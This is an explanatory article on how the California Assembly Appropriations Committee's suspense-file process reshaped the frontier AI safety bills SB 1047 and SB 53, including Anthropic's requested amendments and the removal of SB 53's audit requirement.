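# The California Assembly Appropriations Committee and frontier AI bills

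## How the committee decides which bills advance

The Appropriations Committee of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's Legislature, reviews how much bills would cost the state. Most bills with a significant cost need its approval before the full Assembly can vote on them, and the committee can demand changes to a bill in return for approving it. Although its formal role is financial, it influences legislation on many subjects because most ambitious laws cost the state money.

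AI safety bills mostly put duties on private companies, but the state has to receive the companies' reports, write the rules and take violators to court. California's two best-known AI safety bills concern frontier models, the most capable and most costly general-purpose AI models of their time. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers of these models to guard against catastrophic harm. SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The Appropriations Committee amended both bills before passing them.

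### From the Senate to the governor's desk

Both were Senate bills ("SB" for short). A Senate bill goes through Senate committees and a vote of the full Senate, then more or less starts over in the Assembly. It goes first to one or more Assembly policy committees, each covering a subject such as privacy or the judiciary. The committee members hear witnesses and judge the bill on its merits.

The Office of Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal staff, decides whether a bill has to go to Appropriations. In *Considering fiscal measures and the suspense file process*, the lobbyist Chris Micheli lists the four grounds for sending it there under the Legislature's joint rules: the bill appropriates money, causes substantial state spending, causes a substantial loss of revenue, or substantially cuts spending by reducing or moving an agency's existing responsibilities. He estimates that roughly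 80% of bills go to the two houses' Appropriations Committees.

Committee staff then analyze the bill's cost. They define "fiscal impact" broadly to include new spending, lost revenue, and "cost pressures", the likelihood that a bill will create demands for spending later. The Department of Finance, the governor's budget office, can also take a position. According to Micheli, it usually has positions on many more bills by the time they reach their second house, which for a Senate bill is the Assembly. The governor's administration can therefore make its views on a Senate bill known in Assembly Appropriations, well before the bill reaches the governor.

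A bill qualifies for the suspense file if it is expected to cost $150,000 or more from any state fund in any fiscal year. The suspense file is a list of bills that the committee sets aside and decides together at one hearing. Bills whose main purpose is to create a task force, commission, working group, report or study also go on the file. (The nonprofit news organization CalMatters gives the threshold as $50,000, but that is the main figure for the Senate's committee.) Because $150,000 is very little for a government the size of California's, a bill that makes an agency hire one or two specialists will probably reach the threshold.

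Putting a bill on the file takes a majority vote of the members present, and the process is quick. CalMatters reported that the Assembly committee moved 82 bills there in under two minutes in the spring of 2025. Authors usually waive the chance to present their bills at this point, and members of the public can do little more than give their names and positions. The committee moves quickly partly because it has so many bills to handle. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Hearings* (2026) page listed more than 300 bills for a single regular hearing on May 6, 2026, including measures on companion chatbots, data centers and the use of AI with workers' data.

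Then the bills wait. The committee clears the file twice a year, in May for bills that began in the Assembly and in August for those from the Senate. Nobody testifies at these hearings. The chair reads out a result for each bill, and there are four possibilities:

- The bill passes as it stands ("do pass").
- The bill passes with amendments.
- The committee holds the bill, which normally ends it for the whole two-year session.
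- The bill becomes a "two-year bill". This option exists only in the first year of a session, and it lets the committee take the bill up again in the second year without the author having to reintroduce it.

A bill that passes the committee goes to the Assembly floor. If the Assembly has changed the text, the Senate has to vote again to accept the changes before the governor signs or vetoes the bill. Newsom made that decision on both SB 1047 and SB 53. Miller and Kuang (2026) report in *‘Becerra era’* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promises a more collaborative start with the Legislature.

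In both 2024 and 2025, the committee's August hearing came about two weeks before the Legislature finished its work for the year, so an author who disliked what the committee had done to a bill had very little time to undo it.

### The hearing of August 29, 2025

The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025) covers a morning hearing with 261 Senate bills on file. The committee's chair, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, opened by warning that the state's finances were "still very difficult". Two members moved and seconded the first bill, on insurance data, and with no objection Wicks applied the same motion to every other bill due to pass. She then mostly read down the list, alphabetically by author, giving each bill a sentence or two.

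The committee doesn't call the roll on most bills and instead uses a short label to describe the vote. An "A roll call" means that all members vote yes, and a "B roll call" means that Democrats vote yes and Republicans no. Micheli also describes a "C roll call", with the parties reversed, which is rare and did not come up that day. Wicks often said "Republicans not voting" for bills, including SB 53, that passed on Democratic votes while the Republicans abstained. She had the secretary call the roll on only one bill, Wiener's SB 79 on housing near transit, which passed with eight votes, a bare majority of the fifteen-member committee.

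The wording for amendments is less clear, and it matters for both AI bills. *Frequently Asked Questions about Appropriations Committees’ Actions* (Micheli, 2024) describes two kinds of amendments at this stage: author's amendments, which the bill's author offers or accepts as the author's own, and committee amendments, which the committee makes a condition of passing the bill. Wicks passed many bills "with author's amendments" and many others, including SB 53, "as amended". The second phrase probably means committee amendments, since she named the author whenever the changes were the author's. Two other bills support this reading. She passed SB 640, on college admissions, explicitly "with committee amendments", and for SB 24, on utility costs, she separated the author's changes from the committee's.

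This is still an inference from how she spoke. Micheli uses "Do Pass as Amended" as the general name for the outcome, without tying it to either kind of amendment. The label also doesn't show who wanted the change. An author who learns that a bill will die without some concession can offer that concession as an author's amendment, which will make it sound voluntary.

For a few days, the public also had only short descriptions of most of the amendments. Wicks read these out at the Friday hearing, sometimes ending with "among other changes", and said that the actual language would in most cases be available on Tuesday or later.

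The committee sent 190 of the 261 bills to the floor and stopped the other 71, or about 27%, though about fifteen of those were two-year bills that could still advance in 2026. This result was ordinary. CalMatters reports that between a quarter and a third of bills on suspense usually die there, and that in August 2024 the Senate and Assembly committees together stopped about a third of 830 bills.

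### Who makes the decisions

Formally, the committee's members decide, and a bill needs a majority of those present and voting to come off the suspense file. In practice, a bill stays on the file if no member moves it. Micheli notes that neither house's committee votes on the bills it holds. The Assembly committee announces which bills it is holding, but the Senate committee does not. A chair who wants to stop a bill therefore doesn't need to win a vote against it, and no member has to go on record opposing it.

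In Micheli's account, the chair and the leadership of the house generally decide which bills advance before the hearing, with input from committee members, staff, the bills' authors, the minority party and interest groups. Members rarely challenge the chair's recommendation at the hearing. Micheli, who lobbies this committee for a living, told CalMatters that the chair is the "most influential" person in deciding which bills go forward.

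Republicans have some influence on the committee but can't block bills, because Democrats have enough seats to pass them without Republican votes, as they do on every "B roll call." The vice chair in 2025, Kate Sanchez, was a Republican, and the minority's staff review the bills with the committee's staff before the hearing, which lets Republicans argue for their own members' priorities.

The Speaker leads the Assembly, appoints the committee chairs, and can remove members from committees. In early 2025, Speaker Robert Rivas removed several Republicans from committees, and three Democrats also lost seats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Assembly speaker ousts some Republicans from pivotal committees* (2025). One of the Republicans, Carl DeMaio, said Democratic leaders had warned him to "dial it back" after he publicized a contentious budget hearing. A chair who regularly defied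 the Speaker would risk losing the job, though this doesn't prove that a Speaker dictates what happens to particular bills.

Wicks got that job on November 21, 2023, in Rivas's first year as Speaker. The Los Angeles Times' *California Assembly* (2023) described her as an ally who had helped him win the speakership in a long fight within the party. She is a Democrat from Oakland and has served in the Assembly since 2018. Before that, she helped design the grassroots organization behind Barack Obama's 2008 campaign and worked in his White House, according to CalMatters' *Buffy Wicks*. She is best known in the Legislature for her work on housing, but she has also written technology bills.

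Rivas reappointed her for the 2025–26 session in a letter dated December 27, 2024, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), and she still chaired the committee in May 2026. A new two-year session begins in December 2026, and as of December 5 there appeared to be no public announcement of who would chair the committee. This means little, since the last appointments also came some weeks after the session opened.

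### The dispute over secrecy and cost estimates

Some of the sharpest criticism of the suspense file comes from inside the majority party. Corey Jackson, a Democratic assemblymember whose child tax credit bill died on the file, told CalMatters the process was "non-democratic" and "corrupt". He could not say who had killed his bill when the reporter asked. Micheli thinks the file makes sense in concept, but in *CA Legislative Explainer* he calls the decisions about which bills stay or leave "often mysterious".

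The suspense file is an extreme case of the common Sacramento practice of killing bills without voting them down. CalMatters found that of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session, only 25 did so because a majority of lawmakers voted no. The rest died in ways that usually leave voters unable to tell which lawmakers were responsible.

In the summer of 2024 some Democrats also accused the Newsom administration of inflating its cost estimates for health care bills it disliked, so that the bills would die on the suspense file. The administration insisted its estimates were accurate. Its legislative director for finance, Christian Beltran, later told the Senate's committee that the administration wanted to work with the Legislature on pressing problems, but within the state's "budgetary constraints".

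Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. The cost of a program that doesn't exist yet has to be forecast, and the agency that would run the program is often best placed to do that. That agency usually answers to the governor, so the administration has the means, and sometimes a motive, to estimate high. This makes the accusation plausible but doesn't show that it was true in any particular case.

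The case for the suspense file is that it lets members compare expensive bills by holding them back and deciding them all on one day. If the committee approved each worthy program in the week it came up, the early bills would use up the money and the later ones would get nothing, whatever their merits. Mike Gatto, a former chair, told CalMatters that his mandate was to weigh costs against benefits and make sure the state did not spend more than it had. He said that after he killed colleagues' bills, one targeted him in a reelection campaign and another killed one of his bills in return.

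Lorena Gonzalez, another former chair, rejects the charge of secrecy. She points out that anyone can read the committee's cost estimates and analyses and weigh in before the hearing. She is right that this evidence is public, but an analysis of a bill's cost doesn't explain why the committee held it and passed a costlier one, and the committee gives no reasons when it announces the results.

The budget argument also explains the bills the committee holds better than many of those it rewrites. On August 29, 2025, the changes Wicks read out included a $260 cap on the fee car dealers charge for paperwork, a six-year limit on recovering wages under the Equal Pay Act, and a figure for ride-hailing companies' insurance coverage. She also made the ride-hailing bill contingent on one of her own bills taking effect. These changes all look more like settlements of disputes left open by the policy committees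 than measures meant mainly to save the state money.

Such disputes may end up in Appropriations partly because policy committee chairs can't bring themselves to kill some bills. Gonzalez told CalMatters that when she chaired Appropriations, they came to her with lists of these bills and asked her to kill them.

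## How SB 1047 was changed in August 2024

SB 1047 had met little opposition in the Legislature when it reached Assembly Appropriations in July 2024. The Senate had passed it 32–1, and the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees had approved it 8–0 and 9–1, according to BillSponsor's history of the act. But the Judiciary Committee's analysis, printed on CalMatters' page on the act (2024), lists more than a hundred registered opponents outside the Legislature, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and dozens of startups. Google opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, and Meta registered "concerns".

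### What the bill required in July

The July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the act (2024) had described covered models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

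The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something, with little human oversight, that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. If followed, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it had to specify the tests and results that would show this. Reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but the bill did not define it further. A developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.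 From 2028, developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year.

A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee all this under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. Developers would send the Division their protocols and yearly certifications signed under penalty of perjury, and would report safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The Division would issue guidance that developers had to consider, and would regularly update the computing thresholds for covered models.

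The Attorney General could sue over any violation, whether or not it had harmed anyone, and seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The bill would have created several new costs for the state, and the committee put it on the suspense file on August 7. The state could avoid or recover some of these costs, because CalCompute, the public computing cluster for research, would go ahead only if a later budget funded it, and the Division could charge developers fees to cover its expenses.

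### Anthropic's letter to Wicks

On July 23, Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, wrote to Wicks, the committee's chair, and copied Wiener. The company would not support the bill as written, but committed to supporting it if the Legislature made a long list of changes.

Anthropic agreed with the bill's aim. It wrote that private companies don't have adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that frontier developers should have something like a safety and security protocol. It mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, in which the state could penalize a company for falling short of detailed standards before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its own safety policy, the first in the industry, was less than a year old, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities.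 A state office might get the standards wrong, and developers would have to follow rules that did little to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would have to publish a protocol but could decide its contents. Before any catastrophe, the state could act if a company had no protocol, failed to implement its protocol or lied about it, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

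Anthropic thought this would appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could choose not to guard against one "at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible won't spend much to reduce it, and a company responsible for mass casualties may not be able to pay for the damage. Deterrence therefore works best on developers that already take the risk seriously, so there is some case for checking the others beforehand, even with imperfect standards.

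Opponents also wrote to Wicks. In an August 6 letter, the venture capital trade association NVCA (2024) made an argument suited to a fiscal committee: California had a budget deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes, so losing even a few AI startups could reduce its revenue. NVCA did not estimate how many startups would leave, and few could spend $100 million on training a model. It also objected to language that was no longer in the bill, including a requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability.

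### What the amendments changed

The committee passed the bill with amendments on August 15, and the new text appeared four days later. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the California Legislature's final text, which also includes some floor amendments from August 22.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No Division, but the Government Operations Agency takes over some of its tasks | Mostly adopted |
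| Drop the rule requiring uniform public prices for models and computing | No such rule | Adopted |
| Remove the perjury penalty | Developers submit statements of compliance without the perjury clause | Adopted |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | One of four factors for courts to weigh | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Developers publish it and send a copy to the Attorney General | Mostly adopted |
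| Restrict pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Main penalties only after harm or with an imminent threat, but injunctions possible earlier | Partly adopted |
| Exempt fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Threshold of $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules | Broad protections remain, with lighter duties for contractors | Mostly rejected |
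| End state guidance on what protocols should contain | The Government Operations Agency issues guidance every year | Rejected |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud computing customers | Checks remain | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | 72 hours | Rejected |

The adopted changes all date from the committee stage. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, described each of them in his summary of the committee's amendments, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

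The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which shifted the focus from the result to the developer's conduct. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A developer could take reasonable care and still produce a dangerous model, because even careful testing can miss problems.

The factors for judging reasonable care were less of a change. The July text had already required the Division to propose instructions for jurors to compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies and consider how well the developer had investigated the risks. The August amendments put much the same considerations into the law itself.

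The amendments restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act before any harm occurred if a company never published a protocol or lied about it. The final bill allowed the large penalties tied to computing costs only when there was harm or an imminent threat, even for these violations.

Other changes made the bill stricter. Yearly audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have to publish redacted versions of the auditors' reports. The Government Operations Agency would issue binding rules for auditors, whereas the Division would only have issued guidance. The agency had until January 2027 to write the rules, a year after the first audits were due to begin.

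### Where the Division's tasks went

Calvin writes that the amendments moved the Division's "three most important responsibilities" to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department that would have housed the Division anyway. These responsibilities were updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Anthropic had wanted the agency to have only the power to raise the thresholds.

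The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve the agency's rules and guidance. They expanded it from five members to nine, adding seats for experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The Attorney General would receive the compliance statements, incident reports, and redacted protocols. The amendments removed the Division's power to charge fees and several of its other tasks, including publishing anonymized incident reports and advising on when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency. They saved the state the expense of a new office but left the agency without a dedicated source of income for its share of the work.

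### A weak protocol that has not yet caused harm

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing for a covered model and writes a protocol with tests too vague to detect dangerous capabilities. The model has not harmed anyone and poses no imminent threat.

Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued over the protocol alone and sought up to $20 million. But the court could not have issued an injunction, such as an order to modify or shut down the model, because the bill reserved injunctions for cases of harm or imminent threat.

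Under the final bill, the $20 million penalty is no longer available, but the Attorney General can ask a court to order the developer to comply, and the bill no longer limits injunctions to cases of harm. Calvin notes that existing California law allows injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the state would still need a strong case. In a second letter on August 21, Anthropic (2024) considered this power much narrower than the earlier bill's pre-harm enforcement, but still "a vector for overreach".

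The developer would also face more outside scrutiny, because its redacted protocol would be public and an auditor would report on its compliance each year. The developer would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. If the model later contributed to a catastrophe, the weak protocol would count against the developer in court, and the penalty of up to $20 million would become available again.

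Whether the bill became weaker depends partly on how much the state would have used its power to fine. A $20 million fine gives a company a reason to write a good protocol from the start, whereas an injunction mostly makes it fix a bad one after someone notices.

### Who made the changes

At the hearing, Wicks passed SB 1047 "with author's amendments" that changed the reporting and auditing requirements and narrowed the CalCompute provisions, according to the transcript from CalMatters. She did not mention the Division, the new standard of care or the limits on penalties. Trade press coverage such as THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) featured the removal of the Division prominently. Her summaries are usually this brief, so the omission doesn't suggest that she was hiding anything.

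The committee voted 11–3. The bill's official history lists the result only as "Do pass as amended". The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024) also uses that label for bills Wicks announced with author's amendments.

Better evidence comes from the bill's backers. Calvin attributes the amendments to Wiener, who said he had accepted proposals from Anthropic and others. Some details of the amendments also closely match Anthropic's letter, including the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the choice of the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model.

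The August amendments also reflected Wiener's June promise to the Assembly's privacy committee to keep working on the structure of the Board and on placing CalCompute within California's university system. They enlarged the Board and directed that CalCompute should go to the University of California if possible, neither of which Anthropic had requested.

Wiener made the changes, at least formally, and took many of them from Anthropic. It is less clear how much pressure he was under. No direct evidence shows that Wicks or her staff demanded particular amendments, but her power to hold the bill gave Wiener a reason to compromise with critics before the hearing.

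The state's finances explain only some of the amendments. The clearest saving was on CalCompute. Under the July text, the Department of Technology would have hired consultants to create the cluster, while the final bill required a 14-member consortium to report on how to build one. Cutting the Division also removed the cost of a new office. But the standard of care, the price rule and the fine-tuning threshold mainly affected private companies, so changing them would have saved the state little.

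### Reactions, passage and the veto

In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He wrote that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs but that the company was "not certain of this". The letter was more favorable than Anthropic's position in July, but it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

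Amodei's main remaining worry was the combination of state guidance and mandatory audits. The agency's guidance on protocols was not binding, but its rules for auditors would be, and the auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its requirement of reasonable care. Together, the guidance and audits could bring back some of the prescriptive oversight that Anthropic had wanted to remove. Amodei thought this probably wouldn't happen, but he found the wording ambiguous.

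Some groups had wanted a stronger bill. Oakland Privacy, which had offered to support the bill if Wiener strengthened it, wanted people harmed by AI incidents to be able to sue and the Division to help provide expert witnesses. The final bill did not let those people sue, and it no longer included the Division. For groups that wanted more enforcement, the amendments weakened the bill, even with the earlier audits.

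The concessions didn't satisfy the bill's leading critics. SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024) noted that federal lawmakers were among those objecting. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on its science committee, asked Newsom in mid-August to veto the bill if it passed.

The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on August 28, and FastDemocracy's record lists Wicks and Speaker Rivas among the yes votes. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Only one senator had voted against the stricter version in May, so the amendments did not make the bill less controversial in the Senate.

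Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data.

These objections concerned the definition of a covered model, which the August amendments barely changed. The amendments added a cost threshold for fine-tuned models but kept the main test of 10^26 operations and $100 million. Opponents had raised similar points with the Judiciary Committee in July. The startup accelerator Y Combinator called the computing threshold arbitrary, and the software trade group BSA wanted the bill to focus on high-risk uses. Anthropic had accepted regulation based on a model's size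 and cost, so its proposals did not address these objections.

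## How SB 53 lost its audit requirement in August 2025

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state on frontier AI. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, published its final report in June 2025. The group did not endorse any bill, but it wanted developers to disclose how they manage risks, the state to collect incident reports, the law to protect whistleblowers, and people outside the companies to assess the risks.

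Wiener used SB 53 to put these recommendations into law. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 in May, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists its main disclosure and reporting rules among the changes made later in the Assembly.

The audit requirement came from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whose analysis for a July 16 hearing (2025) compared self-assessment by developers to students grading their own exams. Wiener agreed to add yearly third-party audits and a revenue threshold, and the committee passed the bill 10–0. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the industry had renewed its objections. Appropriations removed the audit requirement six weeks after it was added, before the full Senate had voted on it.

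### The bill that reached Appropriations

The July 17 text applied to "large developers", companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $100 million in revenue the year before. Each of them would have to:

- publish and follow a safety and security protocol, including the danger thresholds it used and what it would do if a model reached one;
- publish a transparency report with each new model, giving the results of its risk assessments and its reasons for releasing the model;
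- report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days, and alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger;
- protect employees and contractors who reported catastrophic risks or violations of the law;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2030.

The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike SB 1047, it set no standard of care, and developers could choose their own tests and safeguards. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for the worst repeat violations. The bill also revived the CalCompute consortium, which would have until January 2027 to produce its plan.

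### What the auditors would have checked

The auditor would have determined whether the developer had substantially followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge that. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to its internal records, and the audit team would have needed expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models.

Suppose a developer's protocol promises a test for biological weapons capabilities before every release, and the company skips the test to meet a deadline. That would violate the bill, and so would falsely reporting that the test took place. But the Attorney General would probably find out only if an employee spoke up or something went wrong. An auditor would ask for the test records, and would have to send the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing the audit.

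A company with clear but undemanding promises could have passed every year, because the audits would not have shown whether its protocol was any good. The developer would also have chosen and paid its auditor and kept the full report, while the summary would have been exempt from public records requests. An auditor who broke the rules would have risked a fine of at most $10,000, probably much less than the audit fee.

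The audit requirement was narrower than what the working group's report proposed. The group mainly wanted outsiders to evaluate the models themselves, partly because thousands of people with varied backgrounds would notice dangers that a company's own staff had missed. A single auditor comparing a company's conduct with its promises can't do that. The group also argued that outsiders have no commercial interest in a reassuring answer. That argument supports compliance audits too, though less strongly when the company is the auditor's client.

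The main objection to audits was that the field was too young. Commenters on a draft of the working group's report cited a lack of evaluation standards and outsiders' difficulty getting access to models. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee responded by delaying the requirement until 2030, and argued that the state should help create a market for auditors because one would not develop on its own. The lack of standards also mattered less for SB 53 than for most audit proposals, because each company's own protocol would have served as the standard.

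### What the bill would have cost the state

The Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) estimated the costs in an analysis for its August 20 hearing. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need about $1.1 million in 2025–26 and $2 million a year after that for eight staff and outside consultants. It told the committee that it could not cover this from its existing budget.

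The Government Operations Agency estimated that the CalCompute consortium would cost $2.5 million but couldn't break the figure down. The committee's staff thought the cost might range from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars. They also expected costs for the Labor Commissioner, the courts and the University of California, which might have to run CalCompute, but did not estimate a total for any of them.

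The analysis does not estimate the cost of the audits separately. Developers would have paid the auditors, so the state's work would mostly have been reading a few summaries a year, including them in an annual report, and occasionally taking an auditor to court. The Department of Justice's estimate stayed at $2 million a year, even in 2030, when the audits would have begun. By that estimate, the department would have spent about $8 million on the bill before then.

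### The decision of August 29

Wicks announced the result for Wiener's SB 53 in one sentence and gave no reason for the changes, according to CalMatters' transcript. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) uses the same wording as she did: "Do pass as amended to strike the third-party audit requirement". The other change raised the threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million.

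The July amendments based that threshold on a company's gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It is easy to confuse with the threshold in SB 1047, which was based on the cost of training a model. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, criticized SB 53 for an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that was not in the bill. The floor analysis of the September 2 text (California Legislature, 2025) also refers to revenues above $500 million.

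The change therefore exempted companies that had trained a model above the computing threshold but earned between $100 million and $500 million a year. The official analyses don't name any. Training at this scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company in this group would most likely be young and spending its investors' money before it had many customers. Its models could still be as capable and dangerous as a much richer competitor's.

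State finances explain little of this. Covering fewer companies might have saved the Department of Justice some work, but the committee never estimated how much, and removing the audits would have saved almost nothing before 2030. The committee kept the department's eight positions, although they were the bill's largest ongoing cost that had an estimate.

The committee also kept CalCompute, which had an estimated cost of $2.5 million. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the audits were not cut to save money, because CalCompute again depended on later funding and cutting it would not have saved money right away. Still, a committee looking for savings had better places to find them than the audits.

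Both later floor analyses only repeat the August 20 figures. The Senate analysis still includes the Justice Department's cost of reviewing incident reports, even though that job had by then moved to another agency.

### Who asked for it

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) gave the clearest explanation in its analysis for a second hearing, on September 11. Its staff listed 13 ways Wiener and the Assembly had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns", with the audits first on the list and the revenue threshold second. The staff did not say which opponents had asked for which change.

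The industry's letters don't settle this either. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote their main July letter about a version of the bill that did not yet include audits. On the threshold, they had asked for a different change. They wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The working group had made the same point. Raising the threshold made this problem worse by exempting more small developers, although it also meant that fewer companies had to comply.

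Anthropic probably didn't propose the $500 million figure. The privacy committee had taken the original $100 million figure from Anthropic's proposal for transparency rules, published that July. Anthropic had worried about mandatory audits in 2024, but its September 2025 letter supporting SB 53 did not mention them. In the letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure and exempting smaller companies.

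The bill's backers said just as little about the audits. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) praised CalCompute at length but did not mention the audits. Wiener did not mention them on September 11 either, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, worried that dangerous developers below the revenue threshold would be "under the radar", he defended the threshold, saying he didn't want to give startups the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI.

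He also said that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration" since the July hearing. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Both men were describing the early September changes. If those talks had already started in August, the governor's office may have wanted the audits removed too. Wiener had good reason to listen, having lost one bill to a veto, but no public statement confirms that this happened.

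The label "as amended" suggests the changes were not Wiener's idea, though he may not have fought them very hard. SB 1047 had included audits, but Wiener left them out of SB 53 until the privacy committee asked for them.

Removing the audit requirement was most likely a concession to the bill's critics, made in Appropriations because that was the next committee with the power to demand it. It is unclear whether the pressure came mainly from the industry, the governor's office or Wicks herself.

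### The larger changes of September

The Assembly amended the bill much more heavily on September 5. Because it made these amendments on the floor, after the committees had finished with the bill, it sent the bill back to the privacy committee three days later. Some of the most important changes to SB 53 were therefore unrelated to the suspense hearing, as the table shows.

| Provision | July 17 text | Law as signed | Date of change |
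|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None | August 29 |
| Revenue threshold for the full requirements | $100 million | $500 million | August 29 |
| Developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold | No duty to publish or report | Short transparency reports and incident reports | September 5 |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | September 5 |
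| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | September 5 |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | September 5 |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | September 5 |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | September 5 |

The September amendments partly reversed the August change to the threshold. Every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, now had to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about its models, such as their release dates, supported languages and intended uses. The $1 million penalty applied only to developers above the revenue threshold. Under the new text, affiliates' revenue also counted toward that threshold, so a small lab belonging to a large company would still face the full requirements.

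Other changes made the loss of the audits more serious by reducing the state's other ways of finding out about problems. The July text required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, but the new text required a report only if the theft led to death or injury. The privacy committee's staff pointed out that outside testers and auditors no longer had whistleblower protection. Large developers must still describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

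The privacy committee passed the new version 12–1. Wicks, who also sits on that committee, voted yes, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025). The full Assembly passed it 45–7 on September 12, by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' count, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

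### New York and Illinois

In July 2025, the privacy committee argued for audits by citing New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that had passed both houses there. According to the committee, the version that passed required independent audits and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

The final New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is closer to California's. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

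Unlike California, Illinois requires large frontier developers to have independent audits. Under its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, the audits are annual and begin in 2028, two years before California's would have started. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls SB 315 the first state law with such a requirement, which implies that New York's final law has none.

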